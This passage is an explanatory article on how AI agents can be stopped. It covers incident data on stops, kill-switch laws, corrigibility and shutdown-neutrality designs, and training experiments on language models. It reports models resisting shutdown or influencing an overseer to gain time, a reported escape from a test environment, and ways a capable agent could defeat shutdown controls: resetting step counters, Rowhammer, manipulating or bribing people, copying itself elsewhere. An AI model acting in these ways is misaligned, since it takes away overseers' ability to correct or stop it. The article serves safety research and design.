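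Two other options are less developed. Chip licences could limit an agent wherever it runs, but only on chips that require a licence. Vermeer has explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down a rogue system and disrupt it. Hall calls this idea far more speculative, and such an agent would also need a reliable way to be stopped.

Unlike a lease, these measures don't set a known maximum time for stopping an agent, so the operator needs to cut it off before it escapes. This is another reason to set a low threshold for any alarm that suggests an escape attempt.

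### What stopped harmful systems in practice

Perez studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classified every incident independently, following instructions Perez had fixed beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

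In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count. The other 241 stops came from:

- companies withdrawing or suspending a system (76)
- government agencies (58)
- courts (41)
- platforms or cloud providers cutting off access (34)
- automatic cut-offs inside the system (32)

The built-in "kill switch" was the least common kind of stop. Perez also asked what could have stopped the other systems. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, which he classified as legal or institutional in 506 cases and technical in 126.

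The pattern was different for systems that acted with little supervision, where the gap was technical in 30 cases and legal in only five. The technical cases included 15 vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents, so they offer limited guidance for something like the office agent. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped or corrected: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept raising the same political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

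The 80% figure comes from a database of reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevents harm is unlikely to make the news, so the figure doesn't estimate how often stops fail in general. The classifications are also uncertain. The two models' labels matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed before applying them to the full set. He also rechecked 24 of the harder or more serious cases where the labels had matched, and changed five.

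The finding that most gaps were legal depends heavily on Perez's decision to classify deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as legal gaps. He accepts that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible, and a reader who gave more weight to that difficulty would count many of these gaps as technical. The low number of automatic cut-offs is stronger evidence, and it suggests that in practice a stop has usually depended on an institution deciding to act.

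### What the law requires

The best-known legal requirement for a stop control is Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

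The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, including Article 14, until as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A firm relying on Article 14 should check which date now applies.

Under the Act, the company that supplies a high-risk system must build in the stop, and the organisation using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. Perez points out that no public authority can trigger the stop itself. Authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market, and the Commission can do the same for a general-purpose model. The Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one.

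No federal law in the United States specifically empowers officials to halt a running AI system. California nearly enacted a shutdown requirement for developers in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", covering training, the model itself and every version under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. On 18 September 2026, he issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch.

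US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers above a certain size, measured by computing power and revenue, to be able to stop a model from running, end a customer's access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a risky action by the model that its developer didn't intend. Developers would also have to preserve the model's weights and records when they stopped it.

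The bill was still in committee in mid-September. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417 among other recent proposals for kill switches. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from around the world. Only seven contained a binding stop requirement. He defines this as a public power to order a stop, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to stop. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. He doesn't claim the list is complete, and he left out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes.

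Of the seven instruments, only the EU act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The California act, by contrast, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. No instrument in the survey covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply, and many let the regulated company judge whether the conditions for a stop have been met.

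Perez proposes an emergency power to order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt an agent that threatens serious and imminent harm. Each order would specify the activity to stop, include reasons and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. It would also set the conditions for restarting the agent and name who could certify that they had been met, which none of the forty instruments does.

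## Designing agents that accept being stopped

Gates, leases and budgets work better if the agent rarely tries to get past them. Suppose a gate fails against one attempt in 1,000. An agent that makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of getting through, but one that makes 10,000 attempts will get through ten times on average. A capable agent would probably do better, because it could learn from its failures. Thornley argues that people should worry when an agent has both the means and the motive to resist. Removing the means is difficult and makes the agent less useful, because it needs tools such as web browsers to do its work. Designers have therefore looked for preferences that would give an agent no motive to resist.

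### What corrigibility requires

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues set out what this involves in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. As Thorstad summarises their general version, the agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their more exact conditions for an agent with a shutdown button:

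1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any sub-agents or successors it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An agent can easily meet some of these conditions by giving up others. For example, an agent that does nothing meets the first four. If an agent is rewarded for shutting down, too small a reward leaves it with a reason to protect itself, and too large a reward gives it a reason to get itself switched off.

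### Paying the agent exactly what it loses

Stuart Armstrong proposed setting the reward so that shutting down is always worth as much to the agent as carrying on. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes his method as adding a varying correcting term to the agent's utility, the number that measures how much it values an outcome.

Suppose again that the office agent values finishing the invoices at 10 and a stop partway through at 2. A correction of 8 raises the value of the stop to 10, so the agent expects 10 whether or not it prevents the stop. The correction has to change with the task. If it stayed at 8 when finishing was worth only 5, the agent would prefer to be stopped and might try to cause it.

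This removes the agent's reason to resist but doesn't give it a reason to keep the button working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that Soares and colleagues could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. If a software update disconnected the office agent's stop button, an indifferent agent wouldn't spend a penny to reconnect it. It might even delete the button's program to free some memory, because any small benefit would be reason enough.

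Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, also identifies a performance problem. Armstrong's agents, and those in a related design by Koen Holtman, act as if they were certain that nobody will shut them down. They would make a long-term investment even if they would almost certainly be shut down before it paid off. The office agent might buy a year's subscription to an accounting service the day before its planned replacement. Thornley also points out that both proposals specify what the agent should value but not how to train it to have those values.

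### Interruptions that don't affect learning

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this in 2016 with safe interruptibility, which uses learning rules that keep interruptions from changing what the agent tries to do.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short corridor, worth 10, or a long one, worth 8. Supervisors halt it on half of its trips through the short corridor, making those trips worth 0. SARSA, a common learning rule, uses the actions that followed, so the robot comes to value the short corridor at 5 and switches to the long one. Another rule, Q-learning, values a situation by the best action available there, even if a supervisor prevented the robot from taking it, so the robot still values the short corridor at 10 and keeps using it. Orseau and Armstrong found that Q-learning is already safely interruptible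 and that a modified version of SARSA can be too.

The method prevents one way of learning to resist, but it doesn't help if the agent works out that a shutdown would stop it from completing its task. A language model could work this out from its general knowledge, even if it had never been interrupted. Nayebi adds that neither indifference nor safe interruptibility ensures that an agent is honest or that its sub-agents accept shutdown.

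### An agent that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach, in which the agent treats being stopped as useful information. In their off-switch game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

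Suppose the office agent has a large invoice that is genuine with probability 0.6 and fraudulent with probability 0.4. Paying a genuine invoice is worth 10, paying a fraudulent one is worth −20, and switching off is worth 0. If the bookkeeper always decides correctly, the agent's options are worth:

- **Pay at once:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- **Switch off:** 0
- **Ask the bookkeeper:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

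An agent that is unsure whether a payment would do harm does best by asking a bookkeeper who will stop the payment only if it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human decides correctly, waiting for the decision is never worse than acting without asking or the agent switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either helpful or harmful.

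The result depends on the stop carrying information. If the bookkeeper decided by coin toss, asking would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off.

A more confident agent facing a less reliable bookkeeper may not ask. Suppose it is 95% sure that the invoice is genuine, and the bookkeeper makes the wrong decision 20% of the time:

- **Pay at once:** 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5
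- **Ask the bookkeeper:** 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.4

The agent pays without asking, and would ask only if the bookkeeper's error rate were below about 9.5%. An agent with no doubt would defer only to someone who never made a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes override people. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the bookkeeper most needs the switch when the agent is confident and wrong, which is when the agent in the game has least reason to leave it alone. Making the agent less confident helps, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it becomes inefficient.

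Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programming mistake in the agent's model of human preferences can remove its incentive to obey. If the office agent's model left out the possibility of fraud, the bookkeeper's refusal couldn't persuade it that the invoice was fraudulent. Carey wanted obedience to depend on a small component that people could check, instead of on the whole model being right. Sven Neth questioned in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) whether the agent would value the information, and added that even if it did, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

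The usual way of training language models may give agents less reason to defer to people. Human raters typically have to choose the better of two answers, even if they can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues show that people forced to choose may contradict their earlier choices and so look less rational than they are. An agent trained on those choices could conclude that people are unreliable. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting raters say that two answers can't be compared. They also prove that an agent must represent its own uncertainty to remain under the supervision of a fallible person. A standard neural network doesn't do this, because it gives only a single best estimate.

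### Ranking the stop above every other aim

A designer could instead penalize disobedience itself. In the earlier calculation, a penalty of more than 4, half of what the office agent would lose by stopping, was enough to keep it from interfering. By the same calculation, a penalty of 1,000 would fail if the agent expected to lose more than 2,000 by stopping. Unless something limits how much the agent can value a task, no finite penalty is always large enough.

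Benavoli and colleagues (December 2025) use a lexicographic ranking so that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading a stop. The agent first compares its options by whether they respect the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. Alphabetical order works the same way, since the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match.

The agent must also prefer shutting down only when someone has asked it to. If it valued shutting down regardless, it would switch itself off immediately. Benavoli and colleagues say that this condition is simple to state but hard to learn from examples of human preferences.

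One suggestion is that a model could give its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, strict priority over user messages. Current models don't reliably rank instructions this way. Benavoli and colleagues note that in Palisade's shutdown experiment, most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

Nayebi's design, from July 2025, gives the agent five separate scores in order of priority:

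1. Waiting for a human decision before acting.
2. Keeping the off switch usable.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding changes that can't be reversed.
5. Doing the task.

Nayebi proves that no single reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward, and where the reward mistakenly gives positive values to some disasters.

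He then combines the five scores using finite weights, which avoid the earlier problem with finite penalties because he limits the task score. Waiting earns +1 on the first score and acting without permission earns −1, a difference of 2. If the task score always lies between −10 and 10, no action can improve it by more than 20, so a weight above 10 on the first score outweighs any gain from the task. The full proof requires a somewhat larger weight to allow for the truth and reversibility scores. The guarantee fails if the task score can exceed its limit.

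In Nayebi's one-step version, the agent always waits for permission, however confident it is and however unreliable the human is. The office agent would ask the bookkeeper about the invoice even though it estimates that asking is worth 7.4 and paying at once is worth 8.5, a loss of 1.1. The bookkeeper would also have to approve every action.

Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good, for instance by waiting for approval from someone who approves the wrong things. His proof that people benefit overall assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever the evidence favours doing so.

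Read literally, the second score penalises any change in the chance that the off switch works, including an increase, so it would discourage the agent from repairing a broken switch. That conflicts with Soares and colleagues' broader idea that a corrigible agent tends to repair safety measures.

The agent also has to learn the scores, and may learn them imperfectly. Nayebi proves that small errors in the scores and in planning lead to only a small chance of breaking a safety rule. Suppose the three safety margins set by the weights are each 10, and the combined error is 0.1. The chance of a violation in one step is then at most (1/10 + 1/10 + 1/10) × 0.1 = 3%. However, the calculation uses the largest scoring error in any possible situation, and testers can measure errors only in the situations they try.

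### No preference about when the run ends

Thornley's theorem applies to agents that prefer to keep running or prefer to be stopped. He proposes training agents to have neither preference, by giving them Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's run up to shutdown. A POST agent can prefer one trajectory to another if both end at the same time, but it has no preference between trajectories that end at different times. Preferring an option here means always choosing it, and having no preference means choosing at random.

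This differs from ordinary indifference, which a small improvement to one option can turn into a preference. If the office agent valued a long run and a short run equally, one more paid invoice in the long run would make it prefer the long run, but a POST agent would still choose at random. Thornley gives the example of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, yet always chooses mint chocolate chip over mint.

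An agent that chose at random whether to resist a stop would be alarming. Thornley replies that an agent in the real world can't be certain when it will be shut down. Whether it resists or allows a stop, every shutdown time remains possible, and only the probabilities differ. He proves that, under some further assumptions, a POST agent facing such choices is neutral, meaning it never accepts a loss just to make one shutdown time more likely than another.

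One example is a badly trained agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first step but is much more likely to reach a second step.

| Choice | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

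An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at either length, so it doesn't resist. This works even though the agent has the wrong goal, which is why Thornley regards POST as a backup in case other training fails.

The argument requires resistance to cost the agent something. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, because resisting uses time and computing power that the agent could spend on its goal. He discusses several exceptions:

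- **Accidents.** The agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Having several ways to stop the agent makes it unlikely to block all of them by chance.
- **Advance arrangements.** The agent might build a robot that will prevent its shutdown only if it receives good news about future profits. Long runs would then be profitable more often. In Thornley's example, the expected value of a long run rises from 2.5 to about 3.3, even though no individual outcome improves. He expects such arrangements to be costly and therefore rare.
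- **Sub-agents.** POST doesn't prevent an agent from creating sub-agents that resist. Thornley argues that exact copies would be neutral too and that training a different kind of agent would be difficult. But the office agent might be able to start a sub-agent on another company's model with a single request, so the firm still needs to control which models it can use.

### Training for neutrality and what it costs

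To train this behaviour, researchers put an agent through the same small task many times. They reward it less for repeating a run length, and they prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. For each reward the agent collects, it receives

*r* = λᵉ × *c*/*m*, where *e* = *a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*

Here *c* is the value of what the agent collects in a run, and *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The current run is number *i*, there are *k* available lengths, and the agent has already chosen this length *a* times. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

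Suppose λ is 0.9, two lengths are available, and the agent chose the short one on its first attempt. If it collects everything it can on the second attempt, it earns a reward of about 0.95 for another short run and 1.05 for a long one. Since it can't remember which length it chose before, its best strategy is to choose a length at random and collect as much as it can in either case.

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried this with simple agents that moved around a grid collecting coins. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. The agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for neutrality and collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen run length. Agents with ordinary rewards scored zero for neutrality and collected 64% to 67% of the coins.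 Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. A neutral agent takes each coin half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary agent always gets 4. Both receive the maximum score for usefulness because each collects everything available in the time it has. If the long run offered 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and still receive the maximum score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday sense of usefulness.

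Thornley's theory offers a partial answer. Outside training, where every shutdown time remains possible, the agent should stop choosing at random. With some further conditions, it would act as if it couldn't affect when it will be shut down, as a person might if they were certain they couldn't affect their chance of dying. It could still give up $1 now to earn $3 later.

It could also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down immediately afterwards, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of shutdown. If it is not shut down, it earns another $100 either way. Honest work is worth $100 on average and stealing only $3, but a neutral agent steals because stealing earns $1 more for any given run length. Thorstad gives the similar example of someone who refuses to pay tax because they would be richer whether or not they went to jail.

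Thornley replies that people can shut down a reckless agent and retrain it to care about not stealing. That answer works well for mistakes people can fix, but less well if the agent's first reckless action is to publish the firm's passwords, so a neutral agent still needs a gate.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed giving an agent the goal of being shut down, an idea that Jarryd Martin and colleagues had also explored. People can then get useful work from the agent by offering to switch it off in return. Conitzer develops the idea in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (March 2026), using two sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach:

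1. The AI's main goal is to switch itself off. If it can't, its second goal is to help people.
2. It starts in an inner sandbox that is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would let it escape.
3. Just outside the inner sandbox is a simple, fast off switch.
4. An outer sandbox, as strong as its designers can make it, surrounds both.

An AI that aims to shut itself down does useful work if it is too weak to reach its off switch, but a dangerously capable one escapes from the inner sandbox and switches itself off. For example, designers could create a public web page that shuts the AI down if anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted web access would then visit that page. To guard against manipulation, designers could let the AI escape by solving puzzles about what other people believe, provided that these are easier than manipulating someone.

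The design deliberately breaks the third corrigibility condition, so the agent may cause trouble to get itself switched off. The office agent could pay a false invoice to make the bookkeeper press the button. Conitzer considers more extreme dangers, such as an AI that destroys the world to make sure it is off, or that creates other AIs before it shuts down to check that the shutdown worked. It might also delay its shutdown while it makes large changes in the world to improve the chances that the shutdown succeeds.

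The goal of being shut down can also make an AI less useful. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls the agent in Martin and colleagues' work "suicidal" because it shuts down immediately if it can. An AI that can't shut itself down might waste time looking for a way to do it, though Conitzer thinks designers could make it worthwhile for the AI to give up after a short search. If the AI found a way later, the shutdown could be worse if people had come to depend on it by then.

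Conitzer sketches a proof that people following this method would never create a dangerous AI. It rests on four assumptions:

- Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI at that weaker level before they build a dangerous one.
- That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

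Conitzer describes these assumptions as rather strong. The last assumption depends on people, who might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. The design also suits an AI that only answers questions better than the office agent. The office agent can send email, so it could probably persuade somebody to visit a web page, and it might therefore switch itself off soon after it starts work.

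### Evidence from language models

Some commercial models already obey nearly every stop order they can verify, although the tests don't show which part of their training is responsible. The experiments on neutrality isolate the effect of one training method. A later write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training two fairly small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written scenarios. Each scenario offered a good and a bad option for both a short and a long run. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs a probability of 99.5% and Llama gave them 79%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50%, and the models almost never chose the bad options.

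The researchers then gave the models 500 scenarios of a kind not used in their training. In each one, a model could give up some of its score to make a longer run more likely. Doing so raised its expected score overall but lowered its score for every run length, so a neutral agent would never do it.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Scenarios where paying was the most likely choice, before and after training |
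|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Training roughly halved the probability of paying but left it well above the zero that the theory requires. A trained model that always gave its most likely answer would almost never pay. But models often choose their answers partly at random, and Qwen would then pay in about 30% of these scenarios.

Llama started below 50% and moved further away from it, so the models weren't just choosing more randomly. But Llama also became reluctant to influence its shutdown when doing so had no downside or improved its score for every run length. It seems to have learned something closer to "leave the shutdown time alone" than to neutrality. This mistake might be safe, but it shows that a model can do better on a test without learning the intended rule.

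An earlier experiment used a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, which could influence a human overseer to gain more time. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. This is weaker evidence, because a model choosing at random between the two options would influence the overseer about 50% of the time.

All these language models chose from written options. None had to give up a real task, and none had working tools they could use to resist. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists tests with more capable agents in realistic computer environments as future work.

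Even much better results would offer a different kind of protection from a gate, because they would only be evidence of how a model is likely to behave, based on the situations researchers had tested. Further training, an attacker's instructions or a situation unlike any in the tests could change that behaviour. A firm could reasonably use this evidence to help decide how much access to give an agent, but it would still need a way to cut off that access. Neutrality removes a reason for an agent to interfere with its stop button, but even a perfectly neutral office agent will carry on paying invoices if someone has disconnected the button.

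## Whether shutdown can be guaranteed at all

Some researchers doubt that anyone can guarantee that an agent will shut down, however good the gates, leases and training are. Computer scientists have proved that no program can predict what every other program will do. A very capable agent might also find a way around any barrier, and a mathematical proof relies on a model of the world that may be wrong. A conditional guarantee, like the one the office firm could give for its bank payments, is still possible, but these problems limit what it can cover.

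### No program can predict every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that always gets this right. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program:

1. The program takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text.
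2. If the answer is "halts", the contrary program runs forever.
3. If the answer is "runs forever", the contrary program halts.

If the programmer gives the contrary program its own text, it does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker is wrong about at least one program. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

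Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this to dangerous AI. They call a machine containable if some control blocks it whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Such a control needs a way to predict harm, and they prove that no general one exists:

1. Take any program and run it in isolation, where it can't affect anyone.
2. Add a second step that harms people and starts only after the first program halts.
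3. The combined program does harm if the first program halts, and not otherwise.
4. A checker that could always predict harm could therefore tell whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

In the office agent's case, the second step could be a payment to a fraudster. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and take the state of the world as input. They conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

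The proof defines containment as requiring a control that never blocks too much or too little. It doesn't rule out a control that blocks too much, such as a gate that refuses everything after a stop order. The result therefore limits how well anyone can judge a running agent's actions, but it doesn't prevent anyone from stopping the agent.

### Choosing a program that halts

When the paper appeared in a journal, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers choose which program to write. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

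Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that engineers can prove things about highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty can't be so restricted. That is a reasonable reason to doubt that we can predict everything an agent will do, but making an agent halt is much easier, because the restriction can go in the software that runs it.

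An interpreter is a program that carries out another program one instruction at a time. This one has a step counter:

1. Set the counter to *N*.
2. If the counter is at zero or the agent's program has finished, end the run.
3. Subtract one from the counter.
4. Carry out the next instruction of the agent's program, then return to step 2.

The counter falls by one each round and never rises, so the run ends after at most *N* rounds. The proof uses no facts about the agent's program, so it holds even for a program that would otherwise run forever. But it assumes that the agent can't change the counter and that every instruction finishes. An instruction to wait for the bank's reply might never finish, so the interpreter also needs a time limit for each instruction.

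*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems that halt by construction. Developers would start with parts that always finish and combine them only in ways that preserve this property. A basic neural network is one such part because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. A language model that writes one token after another might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers already cap the answer's length.

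Turning the model into an agent can remove the guarantee, because the harness may keep calling the model forever even though each call ends. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole system, or a built-in parameter that forces the model into a final state after a set number of rounds. No input can move the system out of that state. They would allow only about 32 such states so that experts could examine each one.

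They also propose a filter that checks each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. It works only if the model halts, because the filter can't check an output that never arrives. It also needs a correct test for bad outputs, which they consider the main practical difficulty. They acknowledge that a system that always halts could still do a great deal of damage before it does.

### What halting leaves open

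An agent that has been proven to halt may still halt much too late. If the office agent's counter allows 1,000 rounds of up to 60 seconds each, the agent could run for 16 hours and 40 minutes. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but a processor performing a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to reach it. To stop the agent promptly, the firm needs a limit measured in minutes, such as a lease, and a way to end the run before that limit.

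The proof covers only the instructions that pass through this interpreter. The agent may have started a second program that has no counter, and some effects, such as a scheduled payment, can outlast the halt, so the firm still has to establish separately that nothing the agent started is running or pending.

A copy of the agent on another computer doesn't have the counter, and stopping it depends on whoever controls that computer. The firm could guarantee that its own interpreter will stop and that its bank will refuse further payments, but not that every copy will halt. These narrow guarantees are still useful. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a guarantee covering only some modules of a system can still reduce how much people have to control actively.

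### An agent that attacks the assumptions

Even if a proof contains no mistakes, a capable agent might get around it by making one of its assumptions false. For example, the agent might find a flaw in the interpreter that lets it reset the counter. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses the same memory cells until bits flip in neighbouring cells, so it can change data it has no permission to write.

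The people who control a shutdown mechanism may be easier to attack than its software. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect that advanced AI will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and warn that giving a small group too much power makes its members targets. People can also undermine a safeguard without an AI's help. According to the same paper, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years.

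Testing can't show whether the assumptions will hold against an opponent more skilled than the testers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, which is more direct evidence because the isolation was supposed to hold.

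The best answer to this argument is that stopping an AI need not require outsmarting it. A grandmaster will beat a novice at chess, but skill at chess won't keep the lights on after someone cuts the power. Tegmark and Omohundro write that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". Its intelligence helps only if it can find a flaw or influence a person, so designers should leave as few opportunities for either as they can. A relay and a few hundred lines of code are much easier to inspect than a whole harness.

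Some assumptions become less safe as agents improve, and a designer can often replace them or rely on them less:

| Assumption | How a capable agent might break it | How to rely on it less |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't change the step counter | Exploit a flaw in the interpreter or the memory | Keep the counter on a separate machine that can cut the power |
| The agent has no second payment key | Find one in a mailbox, or trick an employee into sending one | Have the bank accept payments only from the gate |
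| The people who renew the lease will refuse when they should | Persuade, bribe or threaten them | Require two people, one of whom never reads the agent's messages |
| The agent runs only on the machine the switch controls | Copy itself elsewhere before the stop | Block every outgoing connection except the one through the gate |

Physical control has limits too. Alfonseca and colleagues report Bostrom's argument that even a minimal channel of communication can't be fully safe, and that complete isolation would give up the AI's benefits. The office agent is useless unless it can send requests to the bank and messages to the bookkeeper. Nobody can prove that the bookkeeper won't believe a false message, but the firm can make sure that a deceived bookkeeper can't keep the agent running alone.

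### Proofs about the physical world

Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems would tend to avoid shutdown. He and the physicist Max Tegmark want people to control advanced AI through mathematical proof. Powerful hardware would run only software that comes with a proof that it meets certain rules. An AI could write both the software and the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. One existing proof checker has only 300 lines of code.

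Tegmark and Omohundro's proposals include chips that stop unless they receive a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, much like the chip licences described earlier. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys. They acknowledge that an attacker might set off these sensors deliberately to disable the hardware.

They also argue that proof is the only reliable protection, because if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This argument is strong for a computer with a complete formal description, because the computer has a finite number of states. It is much weaker for an office where people can lend each other keys, because nobody has a complete description of the office.

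Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general framework with three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification if the model is right, or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

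The guarantee for the office agent's payments already has this form. Its world model is the three assumptions about the bank and the key, and its specification is that no payment goes through more than *d* seconds after the stop order.

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds made two of the most substantial criticisms of this programme. The basic objection is that a proof applies to a description of a machine, and the real machine may not match it. Before a NASA rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally checked the design of part of its landing computer. This ruled out certain design errors, but it couldn't rule out a faulty transistor or guarantee a safe landing. Similarly, a proof about a gate's code doesn't establish that the firm is running that code on sound hardware.

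The critics also doubt that anyone can model the most serious dangers. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested DNA-making machines that would require a proof of safety. Dickson replied that predicting whether a virus would harm people would take a simulation of an entire human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compared what such proposals need to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories, though bad wiring is a more pressing concern for a switch that cuts a power cable.

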